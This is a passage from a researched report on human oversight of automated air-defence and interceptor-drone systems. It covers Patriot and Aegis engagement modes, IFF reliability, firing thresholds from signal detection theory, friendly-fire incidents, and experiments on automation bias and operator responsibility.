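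The *Vincennes* case also shows that a service can favour human decisions and still shoot at the wrong aircraft. Kahn and colleagues write that Aegis correctly identified the airliner as climbing, while the crew reported a descending military aircraft. They also write that Aegis identified it as civilian, but Aegis could not determine the aircraft's type. Human procedures can also have risky defaults. According to the Navy's 1991 manual, if time is short and no correct IFF reply arrives, "we must assume that the contact is an enemy".

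Patriot's history is better evidence that organisation matters. When the Army introduced the system, it told crews not to use automatic mode. By 2002 it had made that mode the default. The system's task had changed in between, so this history doesn't isolate the effect of organisation either. But it shows that a service can keep the same two basic modes and still reverse what happens when an operator does nothing.

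Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) puts more weight on design. The advocacy group argues that brittleness and opacity are design problems, and that the conditions for meaningful oversight are largely fixed once a system is in service. It uses this argument to support certifying systems before the government awards a contract. Hawley partly agrees, because the American military usually leaves most evaluation until development is nearly complete and little can still be redesigned.

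The history of Patriot fits a narrower version of the group's claim, because commanders could choose a mode and put launchers on standby but could not order crews to use means of control that the designers had not built. Kahn and colleagues claim only that organisational policies play "a significant role". Their evidence supports that, but it does not show that organisation matters more than technology.

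### A scale of automation

"Semi-automatic" and "automatic" are broad labels, so engineers often use a ten-level scale to make finer distinctions. Sheridan and Verplank introduced it in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978), a study of remotely controlled undersea vehicles. Hawley and colleagues reproduce a later version by Sheridan. The right-hand column below gives approximate equivalents in air defence.

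| Level | What the computer does | Nearest match in air defence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help | The crew identify and engage by hand |
| 2–3 | Offers all the options, or narrows them to a few | A display from which the crew choose a target |
| 4 | Suggests one option | Auto SM, if the crew carry out the engagement |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the operator approves | Semi-automatic mode |
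| 6 | Gives the operator limited time for a veto, then acts | Automatic mode, with time for a veto |
| 7 | Acts, then informs the operator | Automatic mode, with no usable time for a veto |
| 8–9 | Acts, and informs the operator only if asked or if it decides to | No clear match in Patriot or Aegis |
| 10 | Does everything and ignores the operator | An interceptor that nobody can recall |

Between levels 5 and 6, the default changes from waiting for a person's approval to firing unless a person vetoes. A Patriot operator makes this change in one step by switching from semi-automatic to automatic mode. Whether the system then operates at level 6 or 7 depends partly on the threat, since a slow aircraft may leave time for a veto while a missile detected late may not. Standby launchers do not fit neatly on the scale, because a person who returns one to ready in automatic mode allows the system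 to fire without approving a particular target.

A single level also cannot describe a whole engagement, because the level can differ between tasks. An Aegis crew could let the computer assign identities by itself, at level 7, while still ordering every shot themselves. Hawley and colleagues cite advice from the automation researchers Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens to choose the level separately for each function. Designers should consider how reliable the automation is, what happens if it fails, and how it will affect the operator's workload, attention and skills. The three researchers would keep people actively involved even if this somewhat reduced the system's theoretical performance.

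### Interceptor drones

The need to grade each task separately is especially clear with new interceptor drones, because many automate flight much more than target selection. On 8 June 2026, Ukraine's defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, announced a technology that automates 95% of the interception of a Shahed, a Russian attack drone, according to NV's *Ukrainian drones now autonomously intercepting Shaheds, DM Fedorov says*. He described the operator's part as "one click", according to Euromaidan Press' *One click from operator*. *Next-generation interceptors*, from Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, explains that the operator watches targets in real time, selects one and orders the attack. The system then guides the interceptor to the target, recognises it and attacks without further help.

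The ministry does not explain what the 95% measures, which could be steps, time or the operator's workload. The operator still makes the decisions that matter most for human control, choosing the target and ordering the attack, and the interceptor does not launch without the operator's click. A Patriot shot in semi-automatic mode would also count as mostly automatic by any of these measures, since the machine does nearly everything except authorise the shot.

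Varenikova, in *Ucrania usa la IA para derribar drones de Rusia*, a New York Times article in Spanish, names the developer as MaXon, a start-up founded in early 2025. She confirms that its system cannot yet begin a launch automatically. She also describes a demonstration by another Ukrainian manufacturer, SkyFall, in which a pilot kept more control. The software spotted a decoy before the pilot could and marked it with a green square on his screen. The pilot steered the interceptor until he could see the decoy clearly, then handed tracking over to the computer. When the interceptor was close enough, he pressed a button to make it strike. If he had not pressed it, the interceptor would not have received the order to attack.

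With the MaXon system, the operator's last reported decision comes before launch, so more depends on what the interceptor's software recognises when it arrives. If a friendly drone is flying near the chosen target, the software must tell the two apart, and a mistake would in effect replace the operator's choice of target. This can also happen with conventional missiles. According to Hawley, a Patriot missile launched at a false track in 2003 used its own seeker to find a real aircraft.

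The rate of such mistakes with the drones is unknown. The ministry reports a successful combat test in the Kharkiv region, but TechRadar's *L'Ukraine a déjà testé au combat ses premiers drones capables de traquer* notes that no independent technical evaluation is public and that little information about kill rates is available beyond official statements. It lists jamming, decoys, civilian aircraft and friendly drones as conditions that could make autonomous interception harder. SkyFall claims dozens of AI-assisted strikes on Shahed-type drones since November 2025, but that count does not include attackers the interceptors missed or anything else they may have hit.

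Some developers want to automate the choice of target as well. SkyFall told Varenikova that it was testing a system that would launch interceptors as soon as radar detected an attack. This could eventually let one pilot supervise several missions, which appeals to a military short of trained pilots. An opinion article in The Cipher Brief describes another Ukrainian interceptor, Octopus, as designed to detect and destroy drones without approval for each one. The article argues that requiring approval in a saturation attack can lead to more casualties than letting a supervised system fire under rules set in advance. That is plausible if operators cannot keep up, but the benefit also depends on how often the interceptor attacks the wrong aircraft.

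In late September 2026, the Dutch software company Intelic tested a system that automates much of the identification but leaves the launch decision to a person. Its software combined data from several radars, sensors and cameras to identify a mock attacker, and a reconnaissance drone checked the result with image recognition. A person then ordered the launch of an AI-guided interceptor, which hit the target, Military Times reports. Intelic's chief executive, Maurits Korthals Altes, said the process could be fully autonomous, but the test did not demonstrate this. Without the human order, the software would select the target as well as guide the interceptor to it.

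Korthals Altes said that a commander sometimes has only a few seconds to decide whether to fire at a jet-powered drone. One such Russian model flies at 500 to 600 kilometres per hour, according to Euromaidan Press. At 600 kilometres per hour, a drone covers the 8 kilometres in the earlier example in 48 seconds instead of 160. Ukrainian units still sometimes pass operational decisions by phone or chat app, and Anika Kempter, an engineer at Intelic, said that replacing these calls and messages with autonomous systems saves minutes. A delay of that length would leave no time to stop a fast drone. A defence could remove much of the delay by sending radar data and orders automatically, while still requiring a person to order the launch.

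## How the system tells an attacker from a friend

Before a launch, a person or a computer has to judge what the object on the radar is. Armed forces call this combat identification. According to a definition quoted in 1995 by GAO, the American government's audit office, its aims are to reduce friendly fire and to use weapons as effectively as possible. These aims conflict when the evidence is poor. The Office of Technology Assessment, which advised the U.S. Congress, warned in *Avoiding Fratricide* (1993) that very strict precautions against friendly fire could increase casualties from enemy attacks.

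### Movement, radar echoes and position

Speed, height and course are the easiest evidence to get, because any radar track supplies them without the object's cooperation. They usually distinguish an airliner at cruising height from a missile just above the sea, but they help much less with a fighter descending towards its own ship. In 2024 the American cruiser USS *Gettysburg* fired at two friendly jets, and its crew had treated one friendly contact as an incoming anti-ship missile, according to Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire*.

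A radar echo can also reveal what kind of aircraft reflected it. The spinning blades inside a jet engine slightly shift the frequency of the reflected waves, in a pattern that differs between engine types. *Avoiding Fratricide of Air and Sea Targets*, another chapter of the same study, points out that this pattern identifies the engine, not the aircraft. The Boeing 757 airliner and the C-17 military transport share an engine, while F-16 fighters do not all use the same one. High-resolution radar, which was still in development in 1993, could pick out parts of the airframe. A typical radar pulse lasts about a microsecond, in which radio waves travel 300 metres, so an ordinary radar shows an aircraft only as a blob. Pulses of a few nanoseconds could separate the nose from the wings, but the computer would then need a catalogue of how each aircraft looks from every angle.

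Even a correct match identifies only the type of aircraft, not which side it belongs to. In the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq and France fought on opposite sides but flew some of the same types of French-made aircraft.

Commanders can make an aircraft's position a better guide to whether it is hostile by controlling who flies where. They may close a strip of airspace to friendly aircraft except for corridors across it, so that missile crews can treat anything outside the corridors in that strip as hostile. An enemy who watches the traffic can find the corridors, so planners have to move them often. In 1991 friendly pilots entered the Army's air defence areas many times. Patriot batteries shot none of them down, because they had standing orders to hold fire against aircraft. Because of those orders, they also played almost no part in the defence against Iraqi aircraft.

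Other sensors can fill some of these gaps. If an airborne radar follows an aircraft from takeoff at an enemy airfield, the aircraft is almost certainly hostile. But the radar may lose the aircraft behind a mountain or confuse it with another nearby, and the information still has to reach the crew. After the 2003 war in Iraq, the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, found that American air defences lacked the links and software to combine tracks from different sensors, and wrote that a Patriot battery could be "very much alone".

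### Why silence proves little

IFF seems to offer more direct evidence, because the aircraft itself responds to a query about its identity. For decades American forces relied on an encrypted version called Mode 4. A radar operator's equipment sends a string of coded radio pulses towards the object. The aircraft's transponder checks the code and replies only if it is valid, sending three pulses after one of 16 possible delays.

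A correct reply is good evidence that an aircraft is friendly, but silence is much weaker evidence that it is hostile, because a friend can fail to reply for many reasons. Its transponder may be broken or hold the wrong code, or the interrogating equipment may be faulty. According to an Army briefing described in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems*, transponders became overloaded in exercises because so many radars interrogated the same aircraft. Pilots also switch transponders off, and several told the Office of Technology Assessment that they had done so over Vietnam because they feared a reply would reveal their position. Airliners cannot reply to a Mode 4 interrogation, since only military aircraft have this encrypted mode.

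Testing an aircraft's IFF equipment before take-off does not guarantee that it will reply in flight. Armada International's *Who Goes There* (2017) reports that the ground crew of the British Tornado shot down by a Patriot battery in 2003 had tested its IFF equipment and found it working. The Defense Science Board concluded that Mode 4 "performed very poorly" in the 2003 Iraq war, and noted that many training exercises had already shown the problem.

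Mode 5, the replacement, was meant to fix several of these weaknesses. Its stronger encryption makes it harder for an enemy to trigger friendly transponders or imitate their replies. Transponders also wait a random time before replying, so replies from aircraft flying close together do not overlap. Just before firing, a crew can send a last-chance query that triggers a reply from a friendly transponder even if the pilot has left it on standby.

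Early test results were mixed. *Mark XIIA IFF*, a report by the Pentagon's operational testing office (DOT&E), found a "significant improvement" over Mode 4 in a first operational trial in late 2011, although bad weather cut the trial short. But the trial exposed faults in the connection to Aegis that could have led to wrong decisions to fire. After another trial in June 2013, DOT&E's *Mark XIIA Mode 5 IFF* concluded that Patriot and Aegis needed to make better use of the last-chance question. Some command systems could not pass Mode 5 identities directly to others over the military data link because they had implemented its message standard differently. In 2016 the Army began testing a Patriot upgrade meant to improve its use of Mode 5 and reduce false tracks, DOT&E reported.

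### How much evidence is enough

Since none of these clues is conclusive, someone has to decide how much evidence justifies a shot. Signal detection theory, a branch of statistics that engineers developed for radar, gives a rule that minimises the expected cost of the two errors:

*fire when the likelihood ratio for "attacker" > (prior probability of friend ÷ prior probability of attacker) × (cost of a false engagement ÷ cost of a missed engagement)*

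"Friend" here includes airliners and every other harmless object. The likelihood ratio measures the strength of a piece of evidence by dividing the probability that an attacker would produce it by the probability that a friend would. Suppose attackers never give a correct IFF reply and a quarter of friends fail to. The lack of a correct reply then has a likelihood ratio of 4. If only one friend in 50 fails to reply correctly, the ratio rises to 50, so a more reliable IFF system makes a failure to reply correctly stronger evidence of an attacker.

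The prior probabilities describe the traffic before anyone examines a particular object. If there are 1,000 friends in the air for every attacker, the first bracket equals 1,000. The second bracket compares the harm done by each error, and it equals 1 if both errors are equally bad. In that case, a crew should fire only if the evidence is more than 1,000 times as likely to come from an attacker as from a friend. Silence has a ratio of 50, which is far below that threshold.

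The rule comes from comparing the expected harm of firing with that of holding fire. The expected harm of firing is the probability that the object is a friend, given the evidence, multiplied by the harm of a false engagement. For holding fire, it is the probability that the object is an attacker, given the same evidence, multiplied by the harm of missing an attacker. Firing is better when holding fire has the higher expected harm. Bayes' theorem, which shows how evidence changes a probability, turns this comparison into the formula above.

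A crew can combine independent clues by multiplying their likelihood ratios. If silence is 50 times as likely from an attacker as from a friend, and a certain speed and height are 30 times as likely, the combined ratio is 1,500, which exceeds the threshold of 1,000. But clues are often not independent. For example, battle damage can knock out a friendly aircraft's transponder and also make its pilot fly home low by the shortest route. Multiplying the two ratios would then count much of the same evidence twice.

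The harm from each kind of mistake depends on what the crew are defending. *Avoiding Fratricide* contrasts an aircraft carrier with a large area behind several layers of defence. A single attacker could disable the carrier, so in wartime the U.S. Navy treated an approaching aircraft as hostile unless it could show that it was friendly or at least harmless. In the large area, a later layer may still stop an attacker that an earlier one lets through, so defenders presumed that an unknown aircraft might be friendly. If a missed attack is 100 times as harmful as a false engagement, the threshold in the formula falls from 1,000 to 10. Silence with a ratio of 50 would then justify firing, even though the aircraft would still be about 20 times as likely to be a friend as an attacker.

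Crews do not work out this formula in battle, and nobody knows the exact values, but their judgement shifts in similar ways. In training exercises, gunners who had just come under attack were more likely to call the next aircraft hostile. The crews of the shortest-range weapons made the most identification errors, because a jet was very close before they could engage it. The formula leaves out the option of waiting for more evidence.

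### Rare attackers in Iraq

The 2003 Iraq war shows how much the prior probabilities matter. According to the Defense Science Board, coalition aircraft made about 41,000 flights in 30 days, while Patriot batteries engaged nine ballistic missiles. That is about 4,600 friendly flights for each missile engaged. Patriot also shot down two friendly aircraft.

Those two mistakes look rare or common depending on the comparison. They amount to one per 20,500 sorties, but also to 2 of 11 engagements, or 18%. An officer named Green, who had led a Patriot task force in Israel, used the first comparison. In Stars and Stripes' *Army stands behind Patriot missile system as critics question its value*, he counted 15,800 sorties by mid-April and put the success rate at 99.8%, though his own figures give 99.99%. That rate measures how safe an average flight was. A crew about to fire needs to know how often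 an alarm is false, so the relevant figure for them is 18%.

The table shows how the share of false alarms changes with the error rate, assuming that the system recognises all nine real missiles.

| One friendly flight misclassified in every | False alarms in 41,000 sorties | False share of all alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 41 | 82% |
| 10,000 | 4.1 | 31% |
| 41,000 | 1 | 10% |
| 100,000 | 0.4 | 4% |

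Even if a system classified 99.99% of friendly flights correctly, almost a third of its alarms would therefore be false. With 900 missiles instead of nine, fewer than 1% would be. The Board similarly wrote that Patriot's largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks but was a poor match for the conditions in Iraq. Ten years earlier, the Office of Technology Assessment had reasoned in *Avoiding Fratricide of Air and Sea Targets* that when the United States controls the air, an unidentified aircraft is probably friendly, so its silence would probably not justify firing.

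The calculation treats each sortie as one chance of error, but several radars may observe an aircraft many times during a flight. The Board estimated that the roughly 60 Patriot units in the region could have made millions of observations of friendly aircraft. If there were two million, one independent error in every 10,000 observations would produce 200 false alarms, rather than four. But repeated observations are seldom independent, because a broken transponder gives no reply to any query. Some flights probably never came within range of a Patriot battery, which would make the risk to those that did higher than one in 20,500.

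The number of attackers is also open to question. The nine missiles were those that threatened areas Patriot was assigned to defend, but Victoria Samson, an analyst quoted in *Patriot Hype, Patriot Reality* (2003), said an Army report documented 23 Iraqi launches in all. With 23 real alarms and an error rate of one in 10,000, about 15% of all alarms would be false instead of 31%. Two shootdowns are too few to establish a reliable rate.

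Finally, the sum treats all attackers as one group, although each type has its own prior probability. The system classified one of the two aircraft as a ballistic missile and the other as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on a radar's emissions. According to Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications*, the Army later required crews to engage aircraft and cruise missiles manually, but they usually still engaged ballistic and anti-radiation missiles automatically. This rule protects a friendly aircraft only if the system recognises it as an aircraft. If the system repeated either of the 2003 errors, crews would usually engage the aircraft automatically.

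### Chaff and machine-gun fire

Sensors can also misidentify harmless objects as attackers when no enemy is trying to deceive them. On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, the battleship USS *Missouri* fired chaff to protect itself. The Phalanx gun on the frigate USS *Jarrett*, two to three miles away, was in automatic mode and fired a short burst at the chaff. About four rounds hit the *Missouri* and one went through a cabin, but nobody was hurt, according to the Pentagon's account in GulfLINK's *TAB H -- Friendly-fire Incidents*.

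Accounts differ on what led to the shot. GulfLINK places it during an Iraqi missile attack and attributes it to an unexplained malfunction of the gun. The War Zone's *Battleship Missouri's Sailors Brace For Incoming Missiles In Intense Desert Storm Video* places it later that day, after the crew of a British destroyer mistook smoke from an oil well that Iraqi troops had blown up for a missile and warned the other ships. The *Missouri* then fired its chaff, which drifted down between the two ships. If this account is right, there was no attacker, and a human mistake led to the gun's mistake. In both accounts, the gun's automatic checks failed to reject the chaff as a target or to stop the gun from firing towards a friendly ship.

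The Israeli military had made Iron Dome more sensitive because it expected unrest on the border with Gaza. On the night of 25 March 2018, Hamas held an exercise with live ammunition, and the system classified the machine-gun fire as rockets heading for the community of Zikim. "We had five seconds to decide," said Zvika Haimovich, the head of Israel's air defences (quoted in Ahronheim, 2018, *IDF says Iron Dome launch in response to gunfire not a malfunction*). The battery commander chose to intercept. *Iron Dome detected machine gun fire across the border, officials say* (The Jewish Chronicle, 2018) reports that the interceptors found nothing to hit and self-destructed.

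Haimovich denied any human or technical error. In the formula's terms, the military had lowered the firing threshold because it considered a rocket on a town far worse than a wasted interceptor, which costs about $50,000. Ahronheim puts the number of interceptors fired at 10, while Gross, in *$1 million worth of Iron Dome missiles fired at nothing*, puts it at about 20. The false alarm also set off sirens that sent thousands of people into shelters, and Israeli tanks shelled two Hamas positions in response. The commander's involvement did not prevent the mistake, because he had only seconds to check evidence that came from the same oversensitive system.

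### What image recognition adds

A camera can provide evidence that does not depend on radar or on a reply from the aircraft. Image-recognition software trained on labelled pictures compares the shape in the camera's view with the types it has learned. In the interceptor drones described earlier, this can happen before launch, as in the Intelic test, or close to the target, as in SkyFall's demonstration. An interceptor without a crew can take more risk to get a better look. Larry Lewis of the Center for Naval Analyses, quoted by Brookings, recommends letting an uncrewed system move closer to check a possible threat instead of firing quickly in self-defence.

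In an invented example, a radar in a defence against drones raises nine real alarms and four false ones caused by friends, and a camera checks each alarm. The camera wrongly confirms one friend in 20 as an attacker and wrongly rejects one attacker in 20. If its mistakes are independent of the radar's, the expected number of false engagements falls from 4 to 0.2, while the expected number of attackers engaged falls only from 9 to about 8.6. The gain is smaller if the same conditions mislead both sensors. A camera also cannot tell friend from enemy by shape if both sides fly the same model of drone, and it may not recognise anything in cloud or darkness.

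Errors may also be more frequent in battle than in development. Arthur Holland Michel, a researcher at the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research quoted by Brookings, argues that battlefields always vary more than the data used to build and test identification software. A model trained mostly on images of a drone from the side in daylight may misidentify it from behind at dusk.

The published demonstrations and kill counts for interceptor drones do not measure how many attackers the software rejects or how many harmless aircraft it confirms as targets. A useful test would mix hostile, friendly and civilian aircraft at realistic distances and in poor weather, and report the two errors separately.

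## What a human supervisor can do in seconds

Armed forces keep a person at the console partly to catch errors that sensors and software make in identifying objects. To prevent a false engagement, that person must notice that something is wrong, work out what is happening, judge the object better than the machine did and act in the time available. Psychologists have studied these steps, but mostly in laboratories and with people who have never served on an air defence crew.

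### Boredom, then panic

In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, commander of the U.S. Army's air defence centre at Fort Bliss, asked Army researchers about the previous year's friendly-fire shootdowns by Patriot. He described the crews' work as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic" and asked, "How do you establish vigilance at the proper time?" Hawley, who led the Army's work on the problem, thinks it is unrealistic to expect people to stay highly alert for long while nothing unusual happens.

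A unit can wait much longer than a day between engagements. In the 2003 Iraq war, roughly 60 Patriot units engaged nine ballistic missiles in 30 days, or about one missile for every 200 days a unit spent on duty.

In *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948), Norman Mackworth, a psychologist who worked for the Royal Air Force, measured how quickly attention fades. He had people watch a pointer that moved round a dial in small steps and report its rare double jumps. They missed about 16% of the double jumps in the first half hour and about 26% in the second. An air defence system can alert its crew to an attack, so they need not find it on the display. But no alarm sounds when the system misidentifies an object, which is what the supervisor most needs to notice.

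An operator who does notice may still need time to catch up. According to research that Hawley summarises, people who have been watching passively are slower to detect and take control of an abnormal situation. The panic in Vane's message referred to the crew's scramble to work out what was going on. Hawley gives no timings for Patriot crews, but if an operator needed 10 seconds to catch up, that would leave 52 of the 62 seconds in the earlier slow-missile example and only 1.5 of the 11.5 seconds against the fast missile.

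Operators who seldom run an engagement by hand also lose skill. Yet Hawley argues that automation often increases the expertise they need, because they can correct a complex machine only if they understand how it reaches its results. After the 1991 Gulf War, the Army instead cut the training of Patriot crews and staffed them with less experienced people. Hawley concludes that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automatic, whatever mode it is in.

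Even an alert and skilled operator may accept a wrong result without enough checking because it came from a machine. Psychologists call this automation bias. It can lead to both of the errors that matter in air defence. An operator may overlook a real attacker because the system gave no alert (an error of omission), or approve a shot at a friendly aircraft because the system labelled it hostile (an error of commission).

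Better machines can make automation bias worse. In a 2016 review, Lyell and Coiera found that people made more errors of this kind with an aid that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. Operators who have seen a system identify thousands of tracks correctly have little reason to check the next one, even though the system may have misidentified it.

### Identifying aircraft in ten seconds

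In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) studied automation bias in about 9,000 adults from nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants saw a picture of an aircraft and had 7 or 10 seconds to decide whether it belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's. They then received advice from a supposed AI system or human analyst, described as either extensively tested or still in testing, and could change their answer. Each person did this ten times, but received no advice in about one round in nine.

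Participants changed their answer in 23% of the rounds with advice. When the advice came from the AI, the estimated probability of a change was 20% for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25% for those in the middle, and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn attribute this pattern to overconfidence, arguing that people who know a little about AI trust it too much, while those who know more also know its limits.

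The curve is weak evidence about automation bias. Changing an answer was not necessarily an error, because the advice was right in about half the rounds. The differences are also small, and the main regressions explain at most about 2% of the variation in who switched. Participants also had good reason to take advice, because they could barely do the task by themselves. In five practice rounds without time pressure, they averaged 2.65 correct answers, or 53%, when guessing would give 50%.

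Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, found that military cadets and the public differed on this task. Horowitz and Kahn had earlier argued that the public could stand in for the military because there was no reason to expect a difference. The later experiment gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the U.S. Army's academy, and compared them with 702 participants from the earlier experiment who were of similar age and had also attended university. The main comparison used the easier rounds with AI advice, in which participants could check the advice against the picture.

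| Measure | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Share of these rounds in which participants followed wrong AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Estimated chance of following the AI when it was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The cadets were less than half as likely as the public to follow wrong advice, and the difference remained after the researchers allowed for practice scores, age, sex and knowledge of AI. Military education may explain the difference, but the experiment cannot show this. The two groups also answered at different times, the cadets in 2025 and the public in 2022, and the cadets earned a little course credit for taking part.

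Kahn and colleagues also describe the cadets as better at judging how far to trust an aid, because they changed their answers nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as well tested. In the experiment, however, this description was unrelated to whether the advice was correct. The cadets responded sensibly to the description, but the experiment did not test whether they could recognise a reliable adviser from its performance.

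Both groups also seemed to reject correct advice often, in about 44% of rounds for the cadets and 45% for the public. These figures are probably too high. Kahn and colleagues write that they counted only rounds in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer, but the cadet comparison seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed. The 236 cadets each had five easier rounds, 44% of them with AI advice, which makes about 519 rounds with advice, and the comparison includes 516. If so, a cadet who identified the aircraft correctly and kept that answer after the AI agreed would count as having rejected correct advice.

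### Whether the advice comes first

In both aircraft experiments, people made their own judgement before they saw the advice, but an air defence crew usually sees the machine's classification first. In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, Rieger and Manzey (2022) tested whether this order matters under time pressure. Their participants searched X-ray images of luggage for 4.5 or 9 seconds, some alone and others with an aid of high or low reliability.

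The shorter time limit harmed performance with or without an aid when the advice came before the inspection, but harmed only people working alone when the advice came afterwards. In both experiments, people with an aid mostly did worse than the aid would have done by itself. An operator under time pressure may therefore add errors to a good machine's results as well as fail to correct the machine's mistakes.

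### From volunteers to crews

None of these participants had watched a quiet display for hours before the test, and nobody would die if they were wrong. They worked alone, whereas on a warship several people may contribute to an identification. They also had not used the aid for long. A real crew may know its system's typical faults and check for them, or may have stopped checking because the system is nearly always right. Experiments with volunteers may therefore overestimate or underestimate automation bias in crews.

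The aircraft experiments also could not measure errors of omission. In every round, participants saw an aircraft and had a question to answer, so they could not overlook an attacker that the machine had missed.

Kahn and colleagues call their results the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population. If so, as late as 2026 the best such evidence came from students who were not yet officers. For trained operators, the closest evidence is Hawley's account of operational tests of new Patriot software. He reports that incidents like those of 2003 still occurred, especially when a test departed from its script and crews faced something they had not trained for. The tests used real crews and equipment, but he gives no error rates and does not compare these crews with others who had trained differently.

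### How much the operator contributes

If operators usually follow the machine, their approval may have little influence on what the system fires at. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, propose a way to measure that influence. The two engineers, from Tel Aviv University, ask how uncertain the outcome remains once the machine's classification is known. In their model, any remaining uncertainty comes from the human. For a weapon that classifies an object and leaves a person to decide whether to engage it, the human share is:

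*human share = H(decision, given the machine's classification) ÷ H(decision)*

*H* is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. It is the sum, over all possible outcomes, of each outcome's probability times the base-2 logarithm of that probability, with the sign reversed. Two equally likely outcomes have an entropy of 1 bit, and a certain outcome has an entropy of 0. The human share is therefore 0 if the machine's classification fully determines the decision, and 1 if the person decides independently of it.

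Suppose a machine labels half of all objects as attackers, and the operator departs from its label once in 1,000 cases, equally often in each direction. Across all objects, the operator engages half, so the entropy of the decision is 1 bit. Once the label is known, the remaining entropy is:

*−0.001 × log₂(0.001) − 0.999 × log₂(0.999) ≈ 0.011 bits*

The operator's share is 0.011 ÷ 1, or about 1%, even though no shot can happen without the operator's approval.

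| How often the operator departs from the machine | Human share |
|---|---|
| Once in 1,000 cases | 1% |
| Once in 100 | 8% |
| Once in 10 | 47% |
| Half the time | 100% |

A weakness of the measure is that it reflects how much influence the operator has but not whether they use it well. In the last row, an operator who ignores the machine and tosses a coin has a share of 100%. In the first row, the one departure in 1,000 might save an airliner or let a missile through, and the share would be 1% either way. A small share therefore does not prove that the supervisor is useless.

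Douer and Meyer also calculated the share for operators who make the best possible use of the machine's advice. It depends mainly on how well the human and the machine can each distinguish targets from harmless objects. If the machine's ability, measured on a standard scale, is more than twice the human's, the share falls below 20%, and above three times it is close to zero. The share can rise again if operators weigh the two errors very differently from the machine's designers, for example because they consider a false engagement much worse. They then have a reason to depart from the advice of even a very accurate machine.

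### When people interfere too much

*Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (Douer and Meyer, 2019) compared these predictions with what people did. Sixty students judged whether rectangles belonged to a group of longer, defective items or shorter, intact ones, with help from an aid that showed a red or green signal. The researchers made the task easy or hard by changing how much the two groups overlapped. Each student judged 100 rectangles with a better aid, which classified 87% of items correctly, and 100 with a weaker one, which classified 69% correctly.

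| Student's own ability | Aid | Best possible human share | Measured share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Weaker | 69% | 77% |
| Low | Better | 12% | 46% |
| High | Weaker | 87% | 85% |
| High | Better | 47% | 60% |

The model was roughly right except when students with low ability had the better aid. They should have nearly always followed it, but they relied heavily on their own poor judgement. With the aid, they scored 2.0 on the standard scale for telling the items apart, while the aid alone scored 2.3, so they would have done better to copy its signal. The rectangles stayed on the screen for 30 seconds, so lack of time does not explain the result.

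The concern in the aircraft experiments was that people would follow a bad adviser, but these students too often departed from a good one. In air defence, ordering supervisors to be more sceptical could reduce false engagements but increase missed ones. An operator needs independent information, such as a flight plan or a call from a pilot, to know when to intervene.

A later experiment, *Judging One's Own or Another Person's Responsibility in Interactions With Automation* (Douer and Meyer, 2020), paired people who used an aid with people who watched them. The observers gave too little weight to the aid's abilities when judging the user's responsibility. A board of inquiry examining a shootdown is in a similar position and could make the same mistake. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023) extends the approach to past events, with two measures for a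 single interaction and one for the average over many.

Douer and Meyer distinguish causal responsibility from a person's assigned duties and from legal and moral responsibility. An operator who sees that a target is an airliner and lets the system fire is gravely at fault, even if the operator's average causal share is close to zero. Operators may also get the blame for an accident that they had no realistic chance of preventing.

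The model also leaves out time. It can assign the same share to an operator who must approve a shot and one who can only veto it, because both have the same information. In practice, if time runs out before the operator acts, the system holds fire in the first case and fires in the second. Douer and Meyer list time as a topic for future work. Their measure is more useful for a slow aircraft, which the operator has time to judge, than for a missile that leaves only a few seconds.

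### When people make the decision

One response to these problems is to let the machine supply information and leave the decision to people. But in three shootdowns, people fired at the wrong aircraft without a machine recommending it.

The first case is Iran Air Flight 655, which the USS *Vincennes* shot down in 1988. Navy investigators led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty used the ship's recorded data to reconstruct what the crew could have known. The airliner was climbing and its transponder was sending a civilian code. But one operator reported a military code, probably because he had left his equipment querying the area around the airport, where a military aircraft stood, after the airliner had left. Other crew members then reported that the aircraft was descending towards the ship. The investigators called this "scenario fulfillment", meaning that the crew, under stress, unconsciously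 fitted the data to the attack they expected.

The captain had about three minutes and 40 seconds between first hearing of the aircraft as a possible threat and deciding to fire. That is far longer than a crew has against a low-flying missile, but he was also fighting Iranian gunboats, and the extra time did not help because the reports he received were wrong. Kahn and colleagues cite the shootdown as a case of algorithm aversion, in which the crew rejected a correct output from the machine. Fogarty's account fits that description poorly, because the crew misread the data, which people can do even when they trust the machine completely.

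On 8 January 2020, a missile battery of Iran's Revolutionary Guards shot down Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 minutes after it left Tehran, killing all 176 people on board. Iran had fired missiles at American forces in Iraq a few hours earlier and expected retaliation. According to the final report by Iran's Aircraft Accident Investigation Board (2021), the crew had moved the battery and failed to realign it with north, so its bearings were off by more than 100 degrees. The airliner was climbing away from the airport but therefore seemed to be approaching from the south-west.

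The operator tried to report the target, but his message did not reach the command centre. He then fired without the permission he needed, and fired a second missile about 30 seconds later. In 2021, the Canadian government's forensic team found no evidence that the shootdown was premeditated, but criticised Iran for providing too little evidence for its account. If Iran's account is right, the rule requiring human approval from outside the crew did not prevent the launch once a message had failed and one operator had decided to fire. Automatic mode would not have corrected the bearing either, because the computer would have used the same misaligned radar.

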